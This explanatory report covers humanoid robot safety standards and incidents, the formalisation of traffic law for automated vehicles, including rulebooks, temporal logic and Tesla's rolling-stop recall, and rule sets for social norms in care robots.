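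Healthy adults represent a factory workforce reasonably well, but not toddlers or frail people whom a robot helps out of bed.

### When cutting the power causes the harm

If something goes wrong with a robot arm, cutting the power is usually safe, because brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. When its power fails, it can fall on whoever is next to it. (Stopping can also be dangerous for a driverless car, for other reasons.)

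*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of an IEEE study group set up to look for gaps in existing standards. Its researchers collected data on more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. The average robot was 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg, and all but two makers covered theirs in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. If such a machine fails, it may topple or slump and trap anyone underneath. Prather and Keller consider this the key difference from collaborative arms, since a humanoid can hurt a person it wasn't touching.

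By a rough calculation, the average robot releases a little over 500 J when it falls to the ground, assuming its centre of mass is halfway up. The transient limit for a robot arm hitting a person's chest corresponds to about 1.6 J. Only part of the fall's energy would go into a person underneath, but that part would have to be about 0.3% or less to stay within the limit.

The separation formula also gives awkward results for a falling humanoid. A robot modelled as a stiff pole 1.63 m tall, toppling from a lean of 5°, takes about 1.2 s to hit the ground and can land on anything within 1.63 m. Replacing the arm's stopping time and stopping distance with these values raises the required gap from 1.40 m to 4.1 m, and few kitchens have that much clear floor around the robot. A real humanoid would bend at the knees or take a step, so this model indicates only the scale of the problem.

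Robot Today mentions two further hazards. The robot may drop what it is carrying, and its lithium battery may catch fire on impact.

Alternatively, the robot can keep its power on and freeze its arms, crouch or sit down. But the balancing software then becomes part of the safety system and must keep working after another part of the robot has failed. This approach also doesn't help when the battery is empty or a cable is broken.

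Technology columnist Mala Bhargava, writing in Mint (2026), describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. It fell on its back and thrashed until staff pinned it down to switch it off. Bhargava wants home robots to have a hardware switch that cuts power to movement without relying on Wi-Fi or the robot's software. Such a switch would have helped once the robot was on the floor, but pressing it while the robot was still upright could have made it fall. An emergency stop for a humanoid may therefore have to act differently depending on the robot's posture.

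### Standards for machines that balance

Prather and Keller conclude that most existing robot standards assume a machine fixed in place or stable when it stands still. They call stability the "critical bottleneck", the area where performance measures and safety tests are most urgently needed. They propose that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, the IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. They write that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people.

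In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides on the same work, study group leader Prather (2025) argues for classifying humanoids by their abilities, use and risks instead of their appearance. A warehouse robot mainly needs to stay upright and lift safely, while one that cares for older people also needs limits on physical contact and on the trust it invites.

ISO has started with factories, drafting a standard (ISO/CD 25785-1) that sets safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include two-legged and four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces with limited or no public access, and excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A second part will cover how to install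 such robots for a particular job.

In June 2026 the first part of the standard was a committee draft under consultation. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) quotes Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an American trade body. She says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028, which she considers fast for this kind of work. They avoided the word "humanoid" because the industry could not agree on how many arms or legs one needs. Franklin says the scope is narrow because industrial and service robots already have separate standards and humanoids fall on the border between them, so the group is drawing its boundaries to avoid overlap.

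Until then, manufacturers in North America can use TR R15.108, a voluntary technical report on analysing the hazards of legged and balancing robots. Robot Today describes it as a bridge to the ISO standard.

Outside factories, the closest match is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. ISO has been revising it under a broader title, "Safety requirements for service robots", and in June 2026 the revision was a final draft awaiting approval. According to ISO, the new version covers robots in personal, professional and commercial use, and bases its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people touch.

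Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, doubts that this is enough. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he objects that the revision acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour but has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise between a robot and a person. When a robot moves, the person reacts, which changes what the robot perceives and does next, so testing the machine alone misses part of the risk. He also asks whose gait and risk tolerance should set the baseline, and points out that older people, the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the working groups.

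The figures used for robot arms, including the 1.6 m/s walking speed and the Mainz pain thresholds, describe some people better than others. A revised standard with numerical limits would again have to choose which people to represent. Existing methods work better when home robots are kept to narrow tasks in tidy rooms, but Lee rejects this restriction because a humanoid that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults is of little use in a home.

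*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published from 2021 to 2025 and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, including avoiding collisions and handling falls, and fewer dealt with standardisation. Engineers are therefore producing methods that standards could use, but someone still has to set the limits.

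### China's plan for humanoid standards

China's government is writing standards for humanoids as a separate class. In February 2026, a technical committee of its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) presented a national "standard system" for humanoids and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body). Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* reports the announcement, citing the state news agency Xinhua. More than 120 research institutes and companies helped develop the system, and one of its six parts covers safety and ethics. The participants included the manufacturers Unitree and AgiBot, according to Robot Today.

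Recent MIIT announcements suggest that China's system of humanoid standards is closer to an outline than a finished set, although Robot Today had earlier described China as the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids. In August the ministry released a draft guide that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 (周, 2026, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意*, Xinhua).

On 2 December MIIT proposed nine mandatory standards. One covers ethical design, and the other eight include electrical and mechanical safety, according to another Xinhua report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The public had a week to comment. Each standard should take 18 months to write, according to *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (72news.ru, 2026). If work began at once, the texts would be ready in mid-2028, about when ISO hopes to publish its own.

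The Xinhua report gives details only for the ethics standard. A humanoid would have to make clear the whole time it is running that it is a robot, and intimate physical contact would need the user's active confirmation. Each robot would carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter, which could help investigators after an accident. The report mentions the mechanical safety standard only by title, and it is unknown whether that standard will set a minimum distance from the public or limit the speed of a kick.

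Manufacturers aren't waiting for these texts before building humanoids. China made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and an MIIT official expected over 100,000 for the whole year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

The Chinese system and ISO 10218 also differ in what they assess. Robot Today describes a Chinese scale of five intelligence levels, in which a robot keeps its grade wherever it is used. Under the ISO approach, whoever installs the robot must assess each task and workplace afresh. A grade is easier for buyers to use and gives the maker a clear duty, but it doesn't show whether a particular robot is safe in front of a particular crowd. An ISO assessment can show this if the installer knows how to assess the risk.

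### Children in the front row

Often the person operating the robot has no training. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a robot show in a science museum in Xiangyang, central China, in November 2025. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. A museum official added that the operator, posted there by a technology company, was still in training. The girl's family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records but received none.

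The company running the show told China Newsweek that the robot came from Unitree. The magazine reports that museums often order Unitree's robots and have them adapted for shows, so this one may have had other software on board besides Unitree's original software. The article includes no comment from Unitree.

A second kick, which became known around the world, happened on 1 June 2026 at a children's day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi, in north-western China. A humanoid performing martial arts turned and kicked a boy in the stomach, and he doubled over in pain. China Newsweek reports that no barrier separated the robot from the many children standing close to it.

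It is less clear who or what controlled the robot. *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (Liberty Times, 2026), which summarises Chinese media, reports that a park manager was operating it. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes a programmed routine and identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which weighs more than 30 kg. Both accounts may be true, since an operator can start a stored routine by remote control. Neither explains whether the robot could detect a person in the path of its foot, or would have stopped if it had.

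The boy's injury seems to have been minor, but the evidence comes from the people involved, not from a published medical report. According to Kowal, the organisers said he had no serious injuries and did not need hospital treatment. A parent also said he was unhurt in the end, but complained that staff had not reacted and called the police. The park responded by posting videos of the robot wearing a sign that blamed its martial-arts master. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* reports that the park hung up when a Chinese newspaper phoned for an explanation.

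The limits for robot arms show roughly how hard it is to make such a kick safe. If the leg behaves like a 5 kg mass, the transient limit for an adult's abdomen allows about 1 m/s. At that speed the foot would take a second to travel a metre, which is too slow for a martial-arts show. For a blow to the face, as in Xiangyang, the specification gives no transient allowance. Keeping people at a distance is therefore the only way to protect them from a robot that performs real kicks.

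In an accident that did not involve a kick, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre in February 2026, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator. China Newsweek reports that the spectator had soft-tissue bruising and that, again, no physical barrier separated the robot from the crowd.

The case from Saratov, in Russia, is harder to interpret. In September 2026 an electronics shop called Volga Store published footage of Syoma, a humanoid it uses to attract customers. O São Gonçalo's *Robô entra em ‘modo combate’ e ataca cliente em loja na Rússia* describes a man pushing the robot, which regains its balance, goes after him and kicks at him. Employees hold it until they can switch it off. The shop said that Syoma had got out of control and was undergoing an "emotional reboot", that the cause was a mystery and that everyone was fine.

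The Saratov video may have been an advertisement. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* notes that the shop regularly posts comic videos of the robot, and lists a fault, a badly programmed reaction, remote control and a staged scene as possible explanations. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) cautions that the footage does not prove that the robot decided to attack. The video is therefore weak evidence of how humanoids react when pushed. But if it is genuine, staff had to restrain a moving robot by hand because they had no quicker way to stop it.

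Adevărul, citing Reuters, also reports that a humanoid at a demonstration in China kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was unhurt. If a handheld control is the only way to stop a robot, a single blow can leave the operator unable to stop it.

Nobody can calculate an accident rate from cases like these. They reached the press because someone filmed them or a family complained, and no source records how many shows passed without trouble. Some of the accidents were also preventable without a new standard, because a rope a few metres from the robot would have kept the children out of range.

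The draft international standard for balancing robots would not have covered the Urumqi show because the garden was open to the public. If the manager was steering the robot by remote control, the draft would exclude it for that reason too. The existing service-robot standard is voluntary and was not written with two-legged robots in mind.

The manager of another amusement park, whom China Newsweek calls Huang Nan, said that operators don't know what would count as compliance. His park has four trained operators, bans large or fast movements when children interact with the robots, and clears the audience away before large movements. But these measures are voluntary, and he asked what the safe distance should be.

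The separation formula can give a first answer. At a show like Urumqi's, the operator may be the only one watching for children who come too close, so a human reaction time replaces the scanner's 0.1 s. With TRL's estimate of 1.5 s for drivers and the other values unchanged, the gap grows from 1.40 m to about 5 m. This distance doesn't account for the length of the robot's leg or the possibility that the robot falls over.

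## Turning traffic law into rules a computer can check

Drivers have a detailed written code of conduct, which the operators of robot shows lack. RSS covers only the part of that code that concerns collisions. A car can keep every RSS distance and still turn without signalling or run a stop sign on an empty road. Nevada, Ontario and Austria require automated vehicles to obey the traffic code, so someone has to turn sentences written for human readers into formal rules.

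### Two teams, two Nevada rules

In 2022 two companies tested how closely their translations of traffic law into checkable rules would agree. Motional ran an automated taxi service in Nevada, and Kontrol made software that checks whether a vehicle obeys traffic law. They independently translated the same two Nevada rules, one on yielding and one on turn signals. The yielding rule leaves a lot to judgement, while the turn signal rule specifies distances and looked easier to translate.

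The teams agreed beforehand on a template for each rule. It included the rule's purpose and legal source, the conditions under which it applies, and a logical statement that is true when the vehicle complies. The teams could add a measure of how badly the vehicle had broken the rule. For a speed limit, the statement is that the car never exceeds the posted limit, and the measure might grow the further the car goes over it.

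Motional and Kontrol used similar mathematics for space and time but interpreted the law differently. Motional tried to capture the purpose of each rule as well as its wording, which made its rules broader and stricter than the text. Kontrol stayed as close to the text as possible and assumed that other sections of the law covered whatever these two sections left out. For example, Nevada's turn-signal rule sets a minimum signalling distance but no maximum. Kontrol added no maximum, while Motional derived one from other sources, so a car that left its indicator on for a mile could pass Kontrol's check and fail Motional's.

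The intended use also affected the result. Nevada drivers must signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and for 300 feet elsewhere. With a recording of the whole trip, anyone can check this by measuring the distance from where the signal came on to where the turn began. But Kontrol wanted to check vehicles while they were driving, and a monitor on the road often stores only a short stretch of the path. The car may also change its route late, which makes the violation apparent only in hindsight. At 30 mph, a car covers 100 feet in 2.3 s, so a planner that decides on a turn less than 2.3 s before it has already broken the rule.

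The turn-signal rule had other problems that neither team expected in a numerical rule. It applies to any turn "from a direct course", which read literally includes following a bend. The car needs a map to know whether it is in a residential district. A driver who joins a road 80 feet before the next turning cannot signal for the required 100 feet. Another Nevada rule forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before a left turn, which on one reading conflicts with the requirement to signal for 300 feet.

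Yielding was harder because the law never defines it. The software must first work out which vehicle has to give way, which is unclear if two cars reach the junction together or approach at very different speeds. It then needs an area that the two cars must not occupy at the same time. This could be the whole junction, on a strict reading, so that the car waits until the other one has left. A more lenient reading covers only the patch where their paths cross, plus some margin, and that patch depends on how the software predicts the other car's path. The duty lasts "until the driver may proceed with reasonable safety", so the translator must also take a definition of safety from outside the traffic code.

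The teams listed the points where interpretations can diverge instead of presenting their two translations line by line, because they thought two readings might not represent the variety a larger study would find. The experiment is therefore good evidence that honest translators disagree, even over a rule with numbers, but it does not measure how often.

### A halfway language

Rewriting the law in a restricted form of English first can leave less room for disagreement. *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* describes such a language, developed at the University of Warwick by Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues. Every rule has a cause and an effect, in the form "IF something is the case, you MUST (or MUST NOT) do something, UNLESS an exception applies." The vocabulary comes from standard lists of road features and driving behaviour, so that engineers can generate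 test scenarios from the rules and later convert the rules into logic.

Rule 236 of Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to use fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced, and requires them to switch the lights off when it improves. In slightly simplified form, the Warwick version is:

- IF there is fog AND visibility is not seriously reduced, you MUST NOT turn on fog lights.
- IF there is fog AND visibility is seriously reduced, you MUST turn on fog lights.
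- IF visibility improves, you MUST turn off fog lights.

This is much easier to program than the original, but its meaning has changed in two places. The Highway Code's rule only permits fog lights in thick fog, whereas the new version makes them compulsory. The original ban also covers clear nights, but the new version's first line applies only in fog. Neither change is likely to hurt anyone, but both happened in a published example of three short lines. In Rule 162, on overtaking, "should", which marks advice in the Highway Code, also became "MUST", which marks a legal duty.

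The language also permits vague rules. A writer may require the distance to a junction to be "sufficient" or greater than 10 m, but software can check only the second without further data. Irvine and colleagues point out that nobody can verify an instruction to "be aware" of something, but their rewritten overtaking rule still requires a "suitable" gap.

### A stop line in temporal logic

Ordinary logic handles statements that are true or false, such as "the car is behind the line". Traffic rules also depend on order and duration, and temporal logic adds operators for these. "Always p" means p is true at every moment from now on, and "eventually p" means it will be true at some moment. "p until q" means q will become true and p holds at every moment before it does. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left" as examples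 of requirements that engineers can write this way.

Rule 171 of the Highway Code tells drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap before moving off. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, give this translation, written here in words:

stop sign → always( stopped until ( gap and ( gap until enter ) ) )

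The arrow means "if … then". The formula requires the car to stay stopped until there is a safe gap, and the gap to last until the car enters. But "p until q" is already satisfied if q is true at the start. At an empty junction there is a safe gap the whole time, so a car can cross the line without stopping and still satisfy the formula, even though the Highway Code requires a stop there too.

A formula that looks back from the moment of entry avoids this:

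always( enter → ( gap and once[0,T] held[0,h]( v ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x ≤ D ) ) )

Here v is the car's speed and x is the distance from its front bumper to the line ahead. "Held[0,h]" means throughout the preceding h seconds, and "once[0,T]" means at some moment in the last T seconds. Whenever the car enters the junction, there must be a safe gap, and within the last T seconds the car must have completed a stop of h seconds no more than D metres behind the line.

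*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates codification (putting a rule into logical form) from concretisation (deciding what its terms mean in practice). Most of the work here is concretisation. Rule 171 does not specify how long the car must stop. If the minimum duration h is zero, a single speed reading below ε counts as a stop, but if h is 3 s, the car will annoy drivers behind it. The speed threshold ε cannot be exactly zero because sensors are noisy. The distance D must be small enough that stopping at the back of a queue does not count as stopping at the line.

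The line may be worn away or under snow, so the developer must decide whether to trust the camera or the map. "Enter" is also ambiguous. At many junctions a hedge or a parked van blocks the view from the line, so drivers stop at the line, creep forward and look again. If "enter" means crossing the line, the formula requires the car to confirm a safe gap from a place where it cannot see one. It makes more sense to start the check where the car would get in somebody's way.

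"Gap" is the hardest term to define. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) defines it as three consecutive stretches of road: the car's own space before the junction, free space in front of it, and a free stretch on the junction large enough for the car. This describes a single instant, but a driver also has to consider traffic that is about to arrive. Suppose the car must travel 12 m from a standstill to clear the other traffic's path. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 3.5 s, during which an approaching car at 30 mph covers 46 m. At 3 m/s², it needs 2.8 s, and the approaching car covers 38 m. Two developers with different engines or ideas of comfort would therefore define "safe to proceed" differently, even before adding a margin for error.

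Pedestrians are even harder to model. In the model that Schwammberger and Alves use, roads have no pavements, and a pedestrian is either on the crossing or absent. The logic can express that the car must give way to someone crossing, but not that a person on the pavement is walking towards the kerb.

### Language models as translators

Writing such formulas by hand is slow and takes people who know both logic and law, so researchers have tried using large language models instead. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) had models translate rules from the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, into a temporal logic with time intervals. They intended a person to correct the output. One of the two worked examples in the prompt required a car to signal for t seconds before overtaking. As they define the operator in its formula, however,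 a single blink at any point in those t seconds would satisfy it.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, could translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. German courts had derived all 20 rules from a single road marking, the solid white line. One prompt made the model work in four stages: list who may do what and when, describe the traffic scene the rule assumes, convert this into logic, and write the code with an explanation. Experts judged 15 of the 20 results (75%) correct. When the prompt gave 19 worked examples in ordinary English instead of the staged instructions, the model got 60% right, and with examples in a controlled English it got 55%.

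With only 20 rules, these percentages are rough. The staged prompt succeeded on four rules where the ordinary-English prompt failed, and failed on one where the other succeeded, a difference that could easily be chance. The kinds of failure are more informative. One of the court rules bans drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and all three methods lost the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to come out as a plain prohibition, because Prolog has no built-in notion of time. Where a rule mentioned a safe distance, the model tended to create a term called "safe distance" and leave it undefined. Newer models may well make fewer logical mistakes, but they still can't extract a specific distance from a law that doesn't give one.

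Translation works much better when the text is simple. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) reports success rates of 94% to 99% in translating instructions for robots. Its method asks the user for help when the model is too uncertain, which happened in fewer than 0.4% of cases. The instructions described tasks to carry out, whereas statutes have exceptions and a history of court decisions.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) works with actual law, linking Chinese traffic regulations to a classification of traffic scenes. On 5,897 scenarios, this raised the model's accuracy by 36.9% in deriving obligations and by 38.2% in deriving prohibitions. These figures are improvements, not accuracy rates, so they aren't comparable with the 75%. The researchers also built an onboard monitor that checks compliance in real time, and tested it in the field.

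Someone still has to notice when a translation is wrong. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) stresses that a grammatically valid formula may not match the intended meaning, and that people without training in logic struggle to spot the mismatch. It has the model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. A timeline drawn for an empty junction might well have exposed the missing stop in the translation of rule 171.

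### How badly a car breaks a rule

A true-or-false check does not distinguish driving at 51 km/h in a 50 zone from driving at 90. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, also gives each rule a number called its robustness. This number is positive if the car keeps the rule and negative if the car breaks it, and its size is the margin. For "always stay below 50 km/h", robustness is 50 minus the highest speed of the trip, so a car that peaks at 47 scores +3 and one that peaks at 53 scores −3. A rule that something must "eventually" happen is scored at the best moment of the trip instead of the worst. Two rules joined by "and" get the lower of their scores, and two joined by "or" get the higher.

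A runtime monitor can use this number to act as the margin shrinks, before the car breaks the rule, and a planner can search for the path with the largest margin. But a combined score requires a way to compare margins in different units. If a car has 0.3 m to spare on one rule and 0.2 m/s on another, choosing the lower number is meaningless until somebody decides how many metres are equivalent to one metre per second.

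Robustness also ignores how long a violation lasts. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h, and one car drives at 55 for 2 seconds while another drives at 50 for a minute. The first car scores −10 and the second −5, so robustness ranks the first as worse. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the maximum excess speed. By either measure, the second car's violation is worse.

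### A solid line and a stopped lorry

Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, developed rulebooks because a car sometimes cannot keep every rule at once. Motional later used the method. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives a possible course of events a violation score of zero or more. Some rules rank above others, and some pairs have no fixed order. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. No plan is ruled out absolutely, because in an emergency every option may be bad and the car must still choose.

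Suppose a lorry has stopped against the kerb in a lane 3.5 m wide, with a solid line in the middle of the road. The lorry is 2.5 m wide and the car is 1.9 m wide, so the car cannot pass without crossing the line. The developers want 1 m of clearance from stationary vehicles.

| Plan | Collision | Road blocked | Clearance missing | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
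| Pass at 0.3 m | no | no | 0.7 m | 1.2 m |
| Pass at 1 m | no | no | 0 | 1.9 m |
| Pass at 1 m into an oncoming car | yes | no | 0 | 1.9 m |

In one possible ranking, avoiding collisions comes first and not staying stuck comes second, with clearance and the solid line below both. Driving into the oncoming car is the worst plan. Once the road is clear, either way of passing is better than waiting, because not staying stuck ranks above both of the rules that passing breaks. Neither the close pass nor the wide one ranks above the other, since clearance and the line have no order between them. The car passes at 1 m if the developers rank clearance above the line, and at 0.3 m if they rank the line above clearance. If they rank the line above not staying stuck, the car waits until the lorry leaves.

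In nuTonomy's own tests, the planner steered a Renault Zoe around a stationary vehicle in the same two ways, depending on the order of these two rules. In that case, the car had room to stay in its lane if it passed with less clearance.

The ranking is strict, so a centimetre of missing clearance outweighs any distance over the line. Developers can soften this by giving two rules equal rank and adding their scores with weights, but then they must justify the weights. They also need to define "stuck". The rules from German courts that Zin and colleagues used allow drivers to cross a solid line only in exceptional cases, and forbid crossing it to overtake a vehicle that is waiting for oncoming traffic to pass before turning left. A driver can usually tell a lorry waiting to turn from one that has broken down, and the rulebook's ranking is useful only if the car has that information too.

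A ranking can also produce disturbing results. A second test fed the software false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was doing 9.5 m/s and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above the others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues present this second ranking as the principle behind RSS, and it has the same drawback of putting blame ahead of harm.

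In 2019 nuTonomy's working rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They argue that, after public debate, national or global regulation should set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability, rather than leaving them to engineers. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) continues work on the method by combining ranked rules with signal temporal logic.

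### Rolling stops

Tesla's engineers once wrote a precise rule for a custom that the law forbids. Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign and, if nobody is coming, carry on without fully stopping. In October 2020 Tesla added this habit to Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists the conditions. The driver had to have switched the function on, and the car had to be approaching a junction where every road had a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph and with good visibility. No road at the junction could have a speed limit above 30 mph, and the car must have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

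Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. It removed the rolling-stop function through a software update and told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that later releases would also leave it out. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Claims Journal, 2022).

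Musk's argument has some merit. At 5.6 mph, a car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within 1.7 m. Tesla's list of conditions is also far more exact than the judgement of a driver in a hurry. But the conditions depend on what the car detected, so they could still be met if the cameras missed a child. A complete stop gives the sensors more time and shows pedestrians that the car is giving way. The absence of known crashes is weak evidence, because the filing has no figures on how often the cars used the function.

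People who favour strict compliance have other arguments besides this risk. Research from the 1990s linked crashes more strongly to drivers' deliberate violations than to their errors, and a machine has no impatience that could excuse a violation. Traffic codes often give pedestrians more priority than drivers do, so cars that obeyed them would return some priority to people on foot. Strict rules make a car easier to predict and check. Any habit written into software, including breaking a rule, also applies to the whole fleet.

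The case for driving as people do is strongest where the written rules conflict or make no sense for a machine. Nevada's signalling distances may conflict, and Singapore's technical standard for automated vehicles exempts them from checking the rear-view mirror before changing lanes. According to Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, human drivers occasionally need to break certain rules, and building this judgement into a machine may be difficult. Other road users also rely on custom. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign may hit it if it stops, and pedestrians who learn that a car always yields may step out in front of it. But custom does not excuse some violations, such as passing a school bus that has stopped to let children off.

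Crossing the line to pass the lorry and rolling through the stop sign are both violations, but a rulebook would treat them differently. The car crosses the line because a rule its developers consider more important would otherwise keep it stuck. No such rule applies at the stop sign. Slowing from 5.6 mph to a standstill and speeding up again at 2 m/s² adds a little over a second to the trip, plus the time the car stands still. To permit the rolling stop, the developers would have to rank saving that time above obeying the law. Tesla permitted rolling stops in 2020 and reversed the decision fifteen months later, after its two meetings with the regulator.

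## Robots given social norms in words

Traffic rules are hard to translate into logic, but they are written down. There is no written code for whether a home robot should knock before it enters a bedroom, when it may interrupt a conversation, or whose mug it may borrow. People learn such norms by living with one another, and the norms rarely include a distance or force that could be put into a formula. Researchers have tried giving these norms to robots as rules in restricted English, as principles that a language model interprets, and as constraints on the robot's planner.

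### Opening the curtains

SLEEC rules take their name from the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. Each has a "when" and a "then", followed by as many "unless" clauses as its writers need. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), which builds on a method that Townsend and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives an example for a healthcare robot. Slightly shortened, it is:

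- WHEN the user tells the robot to open the curtains, THEN it opens them,
- UNLESS the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why,
- UNLESS the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Each "unless" clause, or defeater, overrides what comes before it, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. A nurse with no training in logic can read these three lines and object to them, perhaps because the window faces the street. The rule is also easy to program. If the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, leave them closed; otherwise, open them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* also gives this version, in which the robot no longer explains itself to the user.

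The terms "undressed" and "highly distressed" still need definitions. Distress comes in degrees, and a person in a dressing gown may or may not count as undressed. The robot also has to look at the user to check whether either term applies, which is itself a privacy problem.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how a team can get from a principle such as respect for autonomy to rules like these, and then to a working machine. Their example is ALMI, a prototype care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help if the person falls. The project team chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

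Ideally, ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users write the rules together. They look for something the robot can observe that stands in for the principle. For autonomy, they might choose whether the user agrees to a call for help. Two of ALMI's rules read, in plain words:

- WHEN the smoke alarm sounds, THEN call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- WHEN a person is on the floor, THEN call emergency support within 4 minutes, UNLESS the person does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

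### Finding the flaws in a set of rules

Both rules look sensible, but they conflict. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The alarm rule requires a call by the third minute after the fall, while the fall rule forbids one until the fourth.

Software can find such cases because each rule has an exact logical meaning. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translated SLEEC rules into a form that standard logic solvers can process. Calinescu and colleagues discuss two newer tools. One compares rules in pairs, accounting for the order and timing of events. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one rule always means obeying the other. For example, a rule to call within ten minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant, since ALMI must already call within two minutes.

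The other tool examines the whole set of rules at once. Its users also list things the robot must never do and things it must remain able to do, and the tool checks whether the rules prevent everything on the first list without blocking anything on the second. In ALMI's case, it found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because that person cannot agree to anything.

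Calinescu and colleagues fix both faults in the fall rule. The ban on calling now lasts one minute instead of four and applies only if the person is responsive and refuses. ALMI therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

The shorter ban removes the conflict with the smoke alarm but weakens the protection of autonomy, because a minute after a conscious user has refused help, no rule stops the robot from calling anyway. An "unless" clause for smoke would have kept the full four-minute ban. The paper's description of how the robot would enforce the repaired rule also mistakenly omits the new condition about responsiveness and blocks the call unless the person agrees. A robot built from that description would again fail to call help for an unconscious person. The tools would catch this error if someone used them to check the final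 software as well as the rules.

The 2026 process includes such a check. Engineers draw a model of the robot's behaviour, and a program searches it for sequences of events that break a rule. In one imagined design, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The program finds a sequence in which five minutes pass between the fall and the call, one minute more than the rule allows.

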